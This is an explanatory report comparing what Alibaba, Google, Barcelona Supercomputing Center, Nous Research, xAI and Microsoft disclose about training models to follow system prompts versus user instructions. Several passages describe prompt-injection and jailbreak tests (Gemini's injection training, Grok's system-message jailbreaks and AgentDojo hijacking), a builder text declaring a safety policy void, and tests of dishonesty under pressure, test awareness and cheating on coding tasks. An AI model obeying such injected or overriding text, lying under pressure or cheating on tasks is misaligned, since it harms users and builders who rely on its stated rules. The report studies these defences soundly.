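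The list refers to the user several times and never to the builder or the system prompt, but this is only weak evidence that it favors the user. The criteria seem to describe good replies in ordinary conversations, where only the user asks for anything, and "the assistant's context" might well include a system prompt.

As with Llama 3, the annotators' choices could still have influenced the finished model through the reward model, which scored eight of Qwen2.5's replies to each query during reinforcement learning. Alibaba describes the queries as a mix of public data and a harder private set, but doesn't say whether any came with a system prompt.

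### The thinking switch in Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) is the first Qwen report to state what a model should do when instructions contradict each other, at least for one setting, the choice between thinking and non-thinking mode. In thinking mode, Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before answering, which helps with hard problems but takes longer and costs more. In non-thinking mode, it answers immediately. A "think" or "no think" flag, a short piece of text in the user's message or the system message, selects the mode. If there is no flag, the model thinks.

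For longer conversations, Alibaba inserted several flags at random into the users' messages and trained the model to obey the last one it had encountered. For example, a customer of the boot shop might ask whether a pair is waterproof and add a "no think" flag, so the model answers without reasoning first. The customer then asks which of three pairs would be best for a wet week in Norway and adds a "think" flag, so the model reasons before it answers. The third message asks whether that pair comes in brown and has no flag. The last flag was "think", so the model reasons again, even though the question hardly needs it.

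Alibaba tested this with ThinkFollow, an in-house benchmark of conversations with flags at random points. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after the fine-tuning stage that introduced the flags and 98.9 after the reinforcement learning that followed. These scores are good evidence that the model learned the rule, and they are much more precise than anything Alibaba reported about system prompts for Qwen2.5.

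Suppose the shop puts a "no think" flag in its system message to save money, and a customer types a "think" flag. The system message comes first in the sequence, so if the rule about the last flag applies to the whole sequence, any customer can override the shop's setting by typing a flag.

Alibaba does not say that it ranks the user above the builder. It describes inserting multiple flags only into users' messages, and ThinkFollow likewise tests whether the model switches modes "based on user queries", so applying either to a conflict between the system message and the user is an inference. It is reasonable to predict that a user's flag would override an earlier one in the system message, since a model that has learned to look for the latest flag may well do so across the entire sequence, but there is little evidence that Alibaba intended this.

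A rule that a person's later messages take precedence over their earlier ones is also compatible with any ranking of the parties. People change their minds, so their latest message is usually the best guide to what they want now. OpenAI's Model Spec has the same rule for instructions with equal authority and still ranks the builder above the user.

The builder also has a stronger way to turn thinking off. Its software can insert an empty block of reasoning at the start of the model's reply, and the model then continues as if it had already finished thinking. This works whatever flag the customer sets, because the builder controls the format in which the model receives the conversation. Alibaba therefore had less reason to train the model on conflicts between the builder's flag and the customer's. An instruction like "Answer only in French" has no such mechanism and works only if the model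 follows it, which is another reason to be careful about extending the rule from thinking to language, persona or topic.

### "User instructions" and role-play in Qwen3

After fine-tuning, Alibaba trained Qwen3 with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, each with its own scoring criteria. Under instruction-following, the Qwen3 Technical Report says the model should accurately interpret and follow "user instructions" about content, format, length and structured output, but it doesn't mention instructions from the developer there.

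Alibaba uses the word "user" loosely in this report, so this doesn't necessarily mean that it cared more about the user's instructions than the builder's. Immediately after explaining that a flag can go in the system message, it says that the design lets the model follow "the user's input". It also calls the limit on how long the model thinks a "user-defined threshold", although the builder would normally set such a limit in a finished product. In these passages, a user seems to be anyone who uses Qwen, including a company that builds a shop assistant with it.

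Alibaba describes three scoring methods but not the criteria for individual tasks, so it is also unclear from the scoring which party, if either, training favored in a conflict. Some tasks were scored with fixed rules. For others, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared replies with a reference answer, or a reward model trained on human preferences scored them without one. Each method could have favored one party, depending on the rule, the reference answer or the human preferences.

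Role-play appears again among Qwen3's fine-tuning tasks for non-thinking mode, alongside coding, mathematics, creative writing and others. Alibaba used automatically generated checklists to assess the quality of these examples, but gives no sample checklist. Its account of Qwen3's post-training has no equivalent of the Qwen2.5 item on robust system instruction, though Alibaba may have reused the earlier data without saying so.

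Alibaba did drop the default system message for Qwen3. Qwen2.5's chat template had inserted it when a builder supplied none, telling the model that it was Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and a helpful assistant. The sample training formats in the Qwen3 report open directly with the user's turn. The change makes no difference to the shop, whose own system prompt would have replaced the default anyway.

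### Character products and newer models

Alibaba also sells a model made for role-play. In its guide to the model, *Role-playing (Qwen-Character)*, Alibaba Cloud tells builders to define the character in the system message. It recommends a profile that includes the character's name, age, personality, occupation and relationships, as well as the style and length of its speech. It says builders should also provide "clear instructions and requirements for the character to follow during the conversation".

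This is Alibaba's plainest statement that the system message should govern a whole conversation, so a builder can reasonably expect the model to follow it throughout. But the advice is about what to write in a profile, and a requirement can apply to the character without restricting the user. If the builder's profile says that a detective speaks only French, the advice implies that the detective should speak French by default. It doesn't cover whether a user may ask the detective to switch to English.

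These reports describe training only up to Qwen3, in 2025. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.7 and may have changed how it trains models on system prompts, so neither the Qwen2.5 item nor the last-flag rule is good evidence of what it intended for the newer models.

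## What do Google's Gemini and Gemma documents say about system instructions?

Google tells builders in some detail where to put system instructions, but discloses little about how it trains models to follow them. Its model cards describe the post-training data in about a sentence, and its prompt guides contain no rule for conflicts between the builder and the user. The most useful evidence comes from Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, because its chat template had no place for a system prompt until Gemma 4 in 2026. Readers can therefore compare Google's disclosures before and after the change.

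### The standard sentence on post-training data

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the post-training data as vetted instruction-tuning data "like Gemini 1.5", with "paired instructions and responses in addition to human preference and tool-use data". Two Google DeepMind model cards, *Gemini 2.5 Flash* and *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, use nearly the same words, and the Deep Think card adds a sentence about further reinforcement learning.

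Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* changed the wording slightly, listing "different types of instruction tuning data", reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data, Google DeepMind refers readers to that card. Google then used the same wording in a training-data summary for Gemma 4, so one description covers both a large hosted model and a small open family that had just gained a system role.

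Very different datasets would fit this description. Suppose Google had collected 1,000 conversations in which a shop's system prompt requires French and a customer asks for English. The description would be accurate whether Google paired them all with French replies, paired them all with English replies, or left them out of the dataset. "Human-preference data" is no more specific, because it covers comparisons made with or without a system prompt in view. When Google gave the standard wording as its answer on how it acquires data, Stanford CRFM awarded it no point.

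These findings need to be checked before they are applied to Google's latest models. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, has 28 entries for Gemini, including a card for Gemini 4 Argon dated October 13, 2026. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about a page to model training, in a chapter on safety and security mitigations. The model description in its August card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), mentions how much the model thinks as the one thing a builder can adjust.

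### What the Gemini reports add

*Gemini*, Google's report on the first generation of Gemini models, explains that the company post-trained two variants because its applications had "varied requirements". Google optimized one for its chat service, formerly called Bard, and the other for developers who use Gemini through its API.

Only the second variant regularly has an outside builder writing its system prompt. Google could have trained that variant to give the system prompt more weight, in which case we would learn little about it by testing the chat service. But the requirements might equally have concerned style, length or format. The split alone shows that Google saw builders' needs as different from those of people chatting with Gemini directly, but not whose instructions should take priority.

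The Gemini 2.5 report briefly describes post-training. Google used the model itself to help with quality control, put more computing power into reinforcement learning, and used two kinds of reward: automatic checks and judgments generated by a model. The report's description doesn't mention system instructions or personas, but either kind of reward could teach a model which instructions to prioritize. For example, an automatic check can easily detect whether a reply is in French, but someone has to decide whether to check for the language specified in the system instructions or the one the user requested. Someone also has to make that decision for a model acting as judge, or the model will make it itself.

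The report's passage on multilingual ability comes close to this example. Google writes that Gemini has "significantly enhanced language adherence", with responses designed to "faithfully respect the requested output language". That would solve the shop's problem if only one party had requested a language, but the shop requests French and the customer requests English, and the passage gives no way to choose between them. It describes better adherence when requests are compatible, where earlier models presumably sometimes slipped into a language no one had requested.

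Google, like Alibaba, sometimes uses the word "user" for anyone who uses the model, including a builder, so the word doesn't help much either. For example, Google describes the thinking budget, a limit that the builder sets through the programming interface, as a way for "users" to trade performance against cost.

Google does describe training Gemini on one kind of conflict. In a May 2025 post, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had fine-tuned Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios containing indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in material the model reads, to teach it to "recognize and disregard" them. This resembles the lowest level of Meta's order for Muse and, like the injection tests on Llama 3, doesn't settle the shop's case. Still, it shows that Google could build training data around conflicting instructions and was willing to discuss it when the subject was security.

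### Gemma without a system role

The format of the earlier Gemma models gives firmer evidence than any of these descriptions. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, which covers Gemma 3 and its predecessors, says the models work "with only two roles: user and model", so the template doesn't support a system turn. Google tells builders to put system-level instructions "directly within the initial user prompt" and relies on the model's general ability to follow instructions. In its example, the user's turn contains "Only reply like a pirate", a blank line, and a question about the meaning of life, and the model answers in pirate speech.

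Google also states that its formatter annotated all the instruction-tuning examples with the same roles that are used at inference, so none of those examples can have contained a separate system turn. The models could still learn to obey a standing instruction at the top of a conversation, as in the pirate example, but because the format gave the builder no role, they couldn't learn that the builder outranks the user.

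A little notation makes the limit exact. Write T(s, u) for the sequence of tokens that the software builds from a builder's text s and a user's first message u. With the earlier Gemma template, the builder's text simply goes in front of the user's, inside the same turn:

T(s, u) = T(nothing, s + u)

The model therefore receives identical input in these two situations:

- A shop writes "Answer only in French", and a customer writes "Actually, answer in English".
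- A user with no shop involved types "Answer only in French", leaves a blank line, has second thoughts and adds "Actually, answer in English".

Suppose the first line of a prompt asks for French and the second asks for English. If a shop wrote the first line and the user wrote the second, a model developer who ranks the shop above the user wants a French answer. If the user wrote both lines, the developer wants an English answer, because users can change their minds. The model receives the same input in both cases, so it answers in French with the same probability *p*. Its error rate is 1 − *p* in the first case and *p* in the second, and these add up to 100% however Google trains it.

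A developer could still train the model to rank instructions without using roles, for example by favoring the opening lines of a conversation over everything later, or by favoring the latest instruction. A builder could also write that customers may not change the rules. But a user can type the same words in the same place, so none of these methods reliably identifies the builder. Gemma 3 receives a "system prompt" as the beginning of a user's message, so anyone who tests the model with one is testing how it treats that part of the message.

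### The system role in Gemma 4

The Gemma 4 model card lists "native support" for the system role among the model's key advances and says it enables "more structured and controllable conversations". The developer's text now has its own turn, with its own marker, so the model receives a different sequence than it would if a user typed the same text at the start of their message. In principle, the model can therefore respond differently in the two cases, such as by answering a shop's customer in French and a user who typed all the text themselves in English.

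Whether a model follows the system turn depends on its training. The same template could be used with a model that always follows the system turn, one that follows whichever instruction came last, or one that has learned to mostly ignore the system marker.

The word "controllable" is some evidence of what Google intended. The builder normally writes the system turn, so Google presumably meant for the builder to control the conversation and for Gemma 4 to follow the shop's request for French. But "controllable" could describe either a system where the builder can forbid customers from changing the language or one where the builder only sets the default.

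Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* recommends a single system turn that combines ordinary instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", with tool definitions and a special token that turns on thinking. Google documents the token only as part of the system turn, so under this format the builder controls thinking. Qwen3's flags for thinking also work in a customer's message.

### Did Google train Gemma 4 on the new role?

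Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes no training on following system instructions, though one would expect it to, and no examples in which the system turn conflicts with the user turn. It describes "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3" and names the new thinking mode as "a significant difference". Its section on instruction tuning covers the examples Google filtered out, some data meant to reduce hallucinations, and formatting.

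The formatting table at the end lists a system turn alongside the user and model turns. It also includes a sample conversation in which someone books a train to Rome. The system turn in that conversation contains the thinking switch and a declaration of a train search tool, but no instructions about persona, tone, language or other behavior.

Google almost certainly trained Gemma 4 on some system turns, because the setting that turns on thinking and the list of available tools both appear there. But a list of tools can't conflict with a customer's request for an answer in English. The report doesn't show whether the training data also included system turns with personas and rules, or whether any of those conflicted with users' requests.

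If Google had built a large set of conflict examples, I would expect it to mention them as a change from Gemma 3, but the omission is only weak evidence that it built none.

The report calls thinking "a" significant difference, so there may be others, and covers instruction tuning in less than a page. Its introduction lists five innovations, mostly about architecture and efficiency, but omits the system role that Google advertises in the card. The most likely reason is that builders choosing a model care more about system prompts than the researchers who read technical reports do.

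One of Google DeepMind's filters removed examples of "mistaken self-identification", presumably replies in which the model claimed to be another company's product. A model that calls itself Napoleon because a builder told it to is also misidentifying itself, in a sense. Google doesn't say whether the filter also removed such persona replies, though a well-designed filter would have kept them.

### An instruction that Gemma 4 follows without specific training

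Google discloses more about training in its prompt documentation. It states there that it trained Gemma 4 on six special tokens for tool use and that, outside tool calls, it did not explicitly train the model on prompts containing the model's earlier raw thoughts.

It also reports that a system instruction asking for a low level of thinking cut Gemma 4's thinking tokens by about 20%, even though thinking is officially either on or off. Google calls this a "byproduct of the model's instructability" rather than something it specifically trained, so it has no perfect wording to recommend.

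Gemma 4 follows at least one kind of system instruction that Google never set out to teach, so its behavior doesn't reliably show what Google intended. Suppose tests showed that it also obeyed a system prompt to answer in French when a customer asked for English. Google might have trained that priority deliberately, or it might be another byproduct of training on system instructions that no user contradicted.

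### Gemma 4's scores

The Gemma 4 report shows large gains over Gemma 3 on instruction-following benchmarks. Google ran Gemma 4 in thinking mode, which Gemma 3 lacks, so part of the improvement may come from thinking.

| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.4 | 98.9 |
| IFBench | 32.0 | 76.0 |
| Tau2, airline | 39.0 | 75.0 |
| Tau2, retail | 6.6 | 86.4 |
| Tau2, telecom | 3.1 | 69.3 |

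IFBench is a harder relative of IFEval, with less familiar constraints.

Tau2 scores partly reflect how a model handles conflicts between system instructions and a user's requests. A simulated customer talks to a service agent that has tools and a written company policy, which normally goes in the system prompt. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent succeeds only if it follows the policy. But an agent can also fail by calling the wrong tool or misreading an order, and the report doesn't separate these kinds of failure. Gemma 3's score of 3.1 in telecom probably reflects poor tool use more than giving in to customers.

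The report contains no test of whether Gemma 4 keeps to a persona or a language over many turns. The model's architecture makes this worth testing. According to the card, the 31B model has 60 layers, and the report gives the ratio of local to global attention as five to one. The roughly 50 local layers can attend to only the last 1,024 tokens. Once a conversation runs longer than that, only about ten layers can attend directly to the system prompt, although information from it can still pass through the text in between.

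Gemma 4 seems able to find information far back in its input. On RULER, a benchmark for long inputs, the 31B model scored 96.4 at 128,000 tokens, compared with 66.0 for Gemma 3 27B. A model has to find an old instruction to follow it, but it may still drift into English even if it can quote the shop's request for French.

### Google's advice on writing system instructions

Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for Gemini builders, includes a sample system instruction to give comprehensive, detailed answers "unless the user requests a concise response specifically". This exception lets the model give a short answer on request without violating the builder's instruction.

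As with the meal planner in the Llama 3 report, the builder has let the user choose, so the example doesn't show whether the system instruction or the user takes priority. The exception is only weak evidence that Google expects Gemini to follow the system instruction without it. It would be redundant if Gemini always put users first, but people often spell out exceptions for clarity, and Google presents the example as a lesson in response format. The guide has no general rule for cases where the builder leaves the exception out.

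The example suggests that, without a published rule, a builder can spell out what the model should do when a user asks for something different. The shop can write "Answer in French unless the customer asks for another language" or "Answer in French even if the customer asks for another language". The first version removes the conflict, while the second only makes it explicit, and the model still has to follow the shop's instruction over the customer's request.

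### Which stage of training shapes Gemini's behavior

If Google did teach Gemini a priority, it might have used fine-tuning examples or reinforcement learning. In a 2026 post, researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared the effects of these stages on safety. They fine-tuned pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's usual mixture of examples, then compared them with the production models.

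The results were very similar on every set of tests. The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe replies, needless refusals, cheating on a programming task, and behavior on 50,000 anonymized prompts from Google's AI Studio. The researchers concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together account for most of Gemini's safety-relevant behavior. They had expected a different result, and they don't claim the finding holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

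None of the tests they describe has a user's instructions conflict with the system prompt. If instruction priority followed the same pattern, the fine-tuning examples would matter most, and Google's 2.5-era cards summarize those as "paired instructions and responses". A commenter on the post asked whether "fine-tuning" here would include training on replies that a model had written under a system prompt, a technique Meta used for Llama. The post doesn't settle this.

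There is also some reason to doubt that priority would follow the pattern, because reinforcement learning clearly improved related abilities in other model families. It made Qwen3 better at following thinking flags and Llama 4 Maverick better at following system prompts. Gemini may differ from those models, or instruction following may depend more on reinforcement learning than safety does.

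## What do other developers disclose about system-prompt training?

Of four other developers, the two smallest explain how they taught a model to follow system prompts but don't say whether the application builder's instructions take priority over the user's. xAI puts its own safety policy first but doesn't rank builders and users. One Microsoft document describes training on conflicting instructions and another gives an order of priority, but Microsoft had not used the second document for training when it published it.

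The small developers are the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public research institute that published the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), and Nous Research, a company that fine-tunes other developers' open models. The *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes one of Nous Research's model families. The xAI passages come from two short documents, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). The Microsoft passages come from Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, and its draft specification, *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*.

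| Developer and model | Document | Date | Training data described | Evaluation reported | Conflict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Salamandra | Technical report | February 2025 | System prompts written to fit existing replies; generic prompts | Qualitative checks of steerability | None in the steerability passage |
| Nous Research, Hermes 3 | Technical report | August 2024 | Role-play (6.1% of tokens); "steering and alignment" (2.5%) | IFEval, MT-Bench | None; follow system and user "exactly" |
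| xAI, Grok 4 | Model card | August 2025 | General methods only | Refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking | None between builder and user |
| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | Model card | September 2025 | Obeying system and user messages within xAI's policy | Refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking | xAI's policy first; builder and user unranked |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 | Technical report | June 2026 | Conflicts between system, developer and user | IFBench, AdvancedIF, MultiChallenge | "Predefined priorities"; order not given |
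| Microsoft, MAI models from 2027 | Draft code of conduct | September 2026 | Not yet used in training | Not applicable | Code, then builder, then user |

### How Salamandra learned to follow system prompts

Salamandra is a family of open models for 35 European languages. Its makers describe steerability as aligning outputs with "developer and user requirements via system prompts", much as Meta did for Llama 3, so they too assume that one reply can satisfy both the developer and the user. They explain more than Meta does about how they built their training examples, and why.

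They started with a shortage. The smaller Salamandra models learned from 272,869 instruction examples, most of them from public datasets, and the team found little public data with a system role. Some of the conversations did contain a substitute, however. In the OpenAssistant dataset, which volunteers wrote, the assistant sometimes gives its name and describes who developed it. A model that learns from such a reply may call itself by another model's name. Google DeepMind apparently dealt with this problem in Gemma 4 by deleting the examples, but the Salamandra team found a use for them:

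1. Take a conversation in which the assistant identifies itself as some other model.
2. Write a system prompt that gives the assistant that identity.
3. Put the prompt at the start of the conversation and leave the reply unchanged.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result, with no training loss on the system prompt or the user's messages.

Including the system prompt in the example means the model can learn to take its name from the prompt rather than learn a fixed name. The team found this "very effective", reporting that the model followed instructions in system prompts and stopped leaking the other identities in its training data.

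Ghost Attention (used for Llama 2) and Ditto (used for Qwen's role-play) both began with an instruction or a character and generated a reply to fit. Here, the team began with an existing conversation and wrote a system prompt to agree with the reply. Because the conversation was over before the prompt existed, the user couldn't have been objecting to it, and these examples would contain a conflict with the prompt only by accident.

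### When a model follows the system prompt too closely

The Salamandra team also noticed that the model's output was sometimes "too conditioned on the system prompt". The team gives no example, but the identity data may be the cause. If most training conversations with a system prompt are about who the assistant is, a model can learn to treat the prompt as the topic of conversation. For example, a customer who asks a shop's assistant about waterproof boots might get an introduction to the assistant instead.

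To correct this, the team randomly added generic system prompts to examples that had none. The model then saw many conversations in which the system prompt had little to do with the question and a good reply didn't mention the prompt.

This detail is useful because few developers disclose that a model can follow its system prompt too closely. But the generic prompts only teach the model to recognize when a system prompt is relevant, which doesn't settle whether to follow it over the user. If the system prompt gives the assistant's name and the user asks how to boil an egg, the model can leave out the name without disobeying anyone. When a customer asks for English, though, the instruction to answer only in French is plainly relevant, and the model has to break it or refuse the customer's request. Training with irrelevant prompts might make a model somewhat more likely to side with the user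 in that case, since it practices answering questions without using the system prompt, but the team reports no test of this.

Human translators then put all these system prompts into the other languages of the fine-tuning data, mainly Catalan and Spanish. This was meant to teach the model to follow a system prompt whatever the language of the conversation, and to stop it from drifting back into the language of the prompt.

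This is close to the French shop's problem. Suppose a shop in Girona writes its system prompt in Catalan and a customer writes in Spanish. If the prompt asks for short answers, the model should give a short answer in Spanish, and the training encourages this. But the same habit of replying in the customer's language breaks the instruction if the prompt asks for answers only in Catalan. The team doesn't describe any examples that would teach the model to tell these two prompts apart.

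Salamandra's post-training ended with supervised fine-tuning. It did not include preference comparisons, which could have taught Llama 3 whether to prioritize the system prompt or the user when the two conflict. Salamandra's behavior in such conflicts therefore probably comes from generalizing from examples in which the system prompt and the user agreed.

### Hermes 3 and the empty system prompt

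Nous Research wanted Hermes 3 to depend on system prompts, whereas the Salamandra team was partly trying to reduce that dependence. Nous made Hermes 3 by fine-tuning the base versions of Llama 3.1. Teknium and colleagues write that the training data encourages the model to follow system and instruction prompts "*exactly* and neutrally", unlike commercial models that refuse some instructions on moral grounds. They think guardrails belong in the application around a model, so they don't describe any policy of their own that ranks above the builder's.

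The Hermes 3 Technical Report also calls the models "highly sensitive to the system prompt". The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, is the most sensitive, and an empty system prompt doesn't necessarily make it act as a helpful assistant. In most chat models, training makes the helpful assistant the default, and the system prompt adjusts it. Developers who use the largest Hermes 3 model may also have to use the system prompt to ask for a helpful assistant. Alibaba avoided this problem in Qwen2.5 with a default system message.

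A model can change its persona with the system prompt and still solve the same arithmetic problems correctly, so high sensitivity to system prompts can be compatible with the reduced variance that Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5.

The example Teknium and colleagues give combines both. The system prompt asks for a helpful assistant that pays attention to detail and speaks only in Shakespearean prose. The user asks how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry", and the model answers "a trio" in antique English. This is a compatible case because the answer uses the builder's style and gives the user the right number.

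Their definition of a system prompt comes closer to ranking instructions. They call it a "meta-command" that guides how the model should interpret all further instructions, which gives it some authority over them. If the system prompt specifies pirate speech and the user asks for a poem, the model should write the poem in pirate speech. But if the user asks the model to stop talking like a pirate, that can't reasonably be interpreted as a request to continue. The aim of following both parties exactly doesn't help either, because the model can't obey both instructions.

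### What the Hermes 3 data could have taught

Nous Research gives the composition of its training data, which the larger developers mostly don't. Of about 390 million tokens, 236 million are general instructions, 24 million are role-play and 10 million are "steering and alignment". Judging by its name, the last category is the most relevant to system prompts, but Teknium and colleagues don't describe its contents. Other categories may also include system prompts, so its 2.5% share doesn't measure how much of the data trained the model to follow them.

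One of their filters may have unintentionally affected how the model prioritizes instructions. They removed refusals from the data, which makes sense for a model that isn't supposed to refuse on moral grounds. But a model sometimes has to refuse a user's request in order to follow its system prompt. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to discuss only footwear, and a customer asks for help with a tax return. To follow the system prompt, the assistant should politely decline. A filter for refusals could delete that reply and keep one that helps with the tax return, so the remaining examples would favor the user's request over the system prompt.

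That is only a possibility, since the report doesn't explain how the filter identified refusals or whether it kept cases like this. The filter also wouldn't affect every conflict. It probably would have kept a French reply to a customer who wanted English, since that isn't a refusal in the usual sense.

Teknium and colleagues tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference comparisons, and found a moderate benefit for the smallest model but a negligible one for the others. They therefore released the larger models with only supervised fine-tuning.

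None of the benchmarks in the Hermes 3 report test how well the model follows system prompts, which Nous Research emphasizes. On IFEval, which has no system prompts, Hermes 3 scored lower at every size than Meta's chat version of the same base model.

| Size | Hermes 3, IFEval | Llama 3.1 Instruct, IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 62.3 | 80.2 |
| 70B | 81.2 | 87.3 |
| 405B | 84.9 | 87.1 |

This doesn't refute the claim about sensitivity to system prompts, since a model could hold a persona well and still miscount words, but it is a reason not to read "exactly" as a measured result. The 70B model's IFEval score rose with each pass through the training data, from 76.5 after the first to 86.6 after the fourth. Nous Research released the version from the third pass, which scored 81.3, because it had the best combined score across benchmarks. The fourth version's scores on other benchmarks had fallen.

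### xAI's safety policy in the system prompt

Nous Research leaves the system prompt to the builder, but xAI writes part of it. When a builder uses Grok 4 Fast through xAI's API, xAI puts a fixed statement of its safety policy before the builder's own text in the system prompt.

The two model cards show that xAI relies heavily on the system prompt. In the Grok 4 card, xAI describes explicit instructions in the system prompt as its primary safeguard against deception, political bias and similar tendencies. The system prompt also contains xAI's refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules. These measures work only if the model follows its system prompt, and xAI cites the model's ability to do so as the reason for this approach.

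xAI measured the effect of one such instruction on Grok 4 Fast using MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that pressure a model to lie. With reasoning on, a short system-prompt instruction to be truthful reduced the rate of dishonest answers from 47% to 21%. With reasoning off, the rate fell only from 63% to 54%. xAI doesn't say which part of the input contains the pressure to lie, so these results don't show that the system prompt overrode the user's instructions.

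xAI also writes in the card that it trains the model to follow further instructions from the system message or the user, provided that they don't break xAI's safety policy. This rule puts xAI's policy above both the builder and the user, but it doesn't rank those two against each other. If the system message requires answers only in French and the user asks for English, neither instruction breaks the safety policy, so under this rule the model should obey both, which it can't do.

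xAI notes that whoever writes the system message can add restrictions, such as a ban on adult content. xAI presumably expects such a ban to hold even when users ask to lift it, since it would be nearly useless otherwise. This inference is reasonable for content restrictions but weaker for preferences about language or tone, which a builder might be happy for customers to change.

Putting the policy in the system prompt also can't, by itself, make the model rank xAI above the builder. Their texts are in the same system message, much as the builder's and the user's texts shared a turn in the earlier Gemma models. A model that has only learned to put system text above user text has no basis for preferring xAI's paragraph to the builder's. It can only use the order and content of the text, and a builder could write a paragraph saying that the policy no longer applies.

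### What the Grok tests compare

xAI tested this kind of attack. It put jailbreaks in the system message in one test and in the user's message in another, then measured how often the model answered harmful requests that it should have refused.

| Model | No jailbreak | Jailbreak in user message | Jailbreak in system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, programming interface | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
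| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 1% |

In these results, the models follow xAI's policy over the builder and the user almost every time, as xAI intends. The results don't isolate the effect of the system prompt's text, because xAI also trained the models to refuse harmful requests. And because the policy overrides both the builder and the user so consistently, the scores don't show which of the two the models would follow if they disagreed.

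A second test, AgentDojo, does set the system prompt against users to some extent. As xAI describes it, malicious tools and users try to draw the model away from the task in its system prompt and toward something harmful, such as sending out private data. These attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4, and 0% or 3% of the time against Grok 4 Fast, depending on whether it reasoned. But a model can refuse to steal data because it is harmful, without ranking the system prompt above the user. The results therefore don't show whether it would follow the system prompt over a harmless request, such as a customer asking for an answer in English.

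The consumer version of Grok 4 accepts no custom system prompts, so xAI is both the model developer and the application builder, and conflicts between an outside builder and a user don't arise. xAI publishes the system prompts for its consumer products, so outsiders can read its instructions to the model, but the prompts don't show how xAI trained the model to weigh those instructions against a user's.

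The conflict rule also needs some caution because the sentence stating it appears in the card for Grok 4 Fast but names a different model, "Grok 4 Code". The same card reports that xAI put an honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast's system prompt, then a few paragraphs later reports that the deployed prompt has no explicit instruction of that kind. The most likely explanation is that xAI reused text from other cards without fully updating it. The rule is therefore decent evidence of xAI's general approach in mid-2025, weaker evidence of how xAI trained Grok 4 Fast, and weaker still for the Grok models released since.

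### Microsoft's training on conflicting instructions

Microsoft AI reports that it trained its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, to respect an instruction hierarchy by including "adversarial cases with conflicting system, developer, and user instructions." The Llama 3 and Qwen reports are unclear about this kind of training.

The report distinguishes three sources of instructions. Users give instructions in the conversation, API customers such as the French shop use developer instructions, and "platform owners" use "privileged system instructions". The model should respond to all of them "according to predefined priorities".

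Microsoft generated much of the data automatically:

1. A language model writes instructions, along with what Microsoft calls a "model spec", apparently a description of the behavior it wants in that example. It works from a list of constraint types that people compiled.
2. The pipeline builds scenarios around the instructions. They cover more than 40 domains, several languages, and both short and long dialogues. Some include system, developer and user messages together, and some of those messages conflict.
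3. Each scenario has a rubric, and a critique step checks that the rubric suits the scenario and rewrites it where necessary.
4. Filters remove examples with ambiguous rubrics, and examples that the model finds too easy or can't solve.

The last step makes it more likely that the surviving conflicts taught the model a definite priority. The filter for unsolvable examples should have removed any rubric that required a reply to be both French-only and English-only. A rubric that did not specify which language was right should have failed the ambiguity check. In the remaining conflicts, the rubric gives one side priority or describes an acceptable compromise.

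### Why the rubric decides

Microsoft combined its rewards in a way that gives the rubrics even more influence. During reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of replies to each prompt. Software checks the instructions it can verify, such as a word limit, and a language model judges the other criteria one at a time. A separate reward model, which Microsoft trained on human preferences, scores general quality.

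The simplest way to combine these would be to add them. Suppose the rubric awards 1 point for following a rule to reply in French, and quality is scored from 1 to 5. A plain French reply might earn 1 + 3 = 4, and a more polished English reply 0 + 4.5 = 4.5. Training would then favor the English reply, although it breaks the rule.

Microsoft avoided this by counting the quality score only when all the replies in a group are tied on following instructions. As long as some replies are in French and others in English, only the rubric counts, and training favors French. Once every reply is in French, training favors the replies with the highest quality scores. A general human preference for replies that give customers what they ask for therefore can't override the rubric.

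In an audit of safety training, Microsoft's reward model gave 87.8% of policy-violating replies a score of at least 3, on what appears to be the annotators' five-point scale. Microsoft therefore gives any unsafe reply the minimum reward, however good it is otherwise. Llama 2's two reward models worked similarly, but Llama 2 had no equivalent for instructions from different parties.

### The order that Microsoft left out

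Microsoft does not state the order of priority. However, it calls the system instructions "privileged", lists system, developer and user in that sequence, and cites the 2024 paper on instruction hierarchies by Wallace and colleagues, which Meta also credits for Muse. These details suggest that the platform owner comes first, the builder second and the user third, in which case the model should keep answering the shop's customer in French.

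That inference is strong, and much better supported than anything similar for Llama 3 or Qwen2.5. But Microsoft doesn't say what exceptions there are, if any, such as letting a user change a language that the builder set only as a default. It also calls the conflict cases "adversarial", which could mean any disagreement or mainly attempts by a user to trick the model. If the training data held few ordinary requests like the customer's, the model would have to generalize to them.

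The training on conflicts also reached the final model indirectly, through another model's replies. Microsoft trained three specialist models, one for science and competitive coding, one for agentic tasks, and one for helpfulness and safety, and taught the hierarchy to the third. It then trained one combined model on replies from all three. The helpfulness and safety model supplied 33% of those examples but only 2% of the tokens, because reasoning about mathematics and code is much longer. A final, lighter round of reinforcement learning used a version of the same helpfulness and safety recipe, mainly to improve refusals and style.

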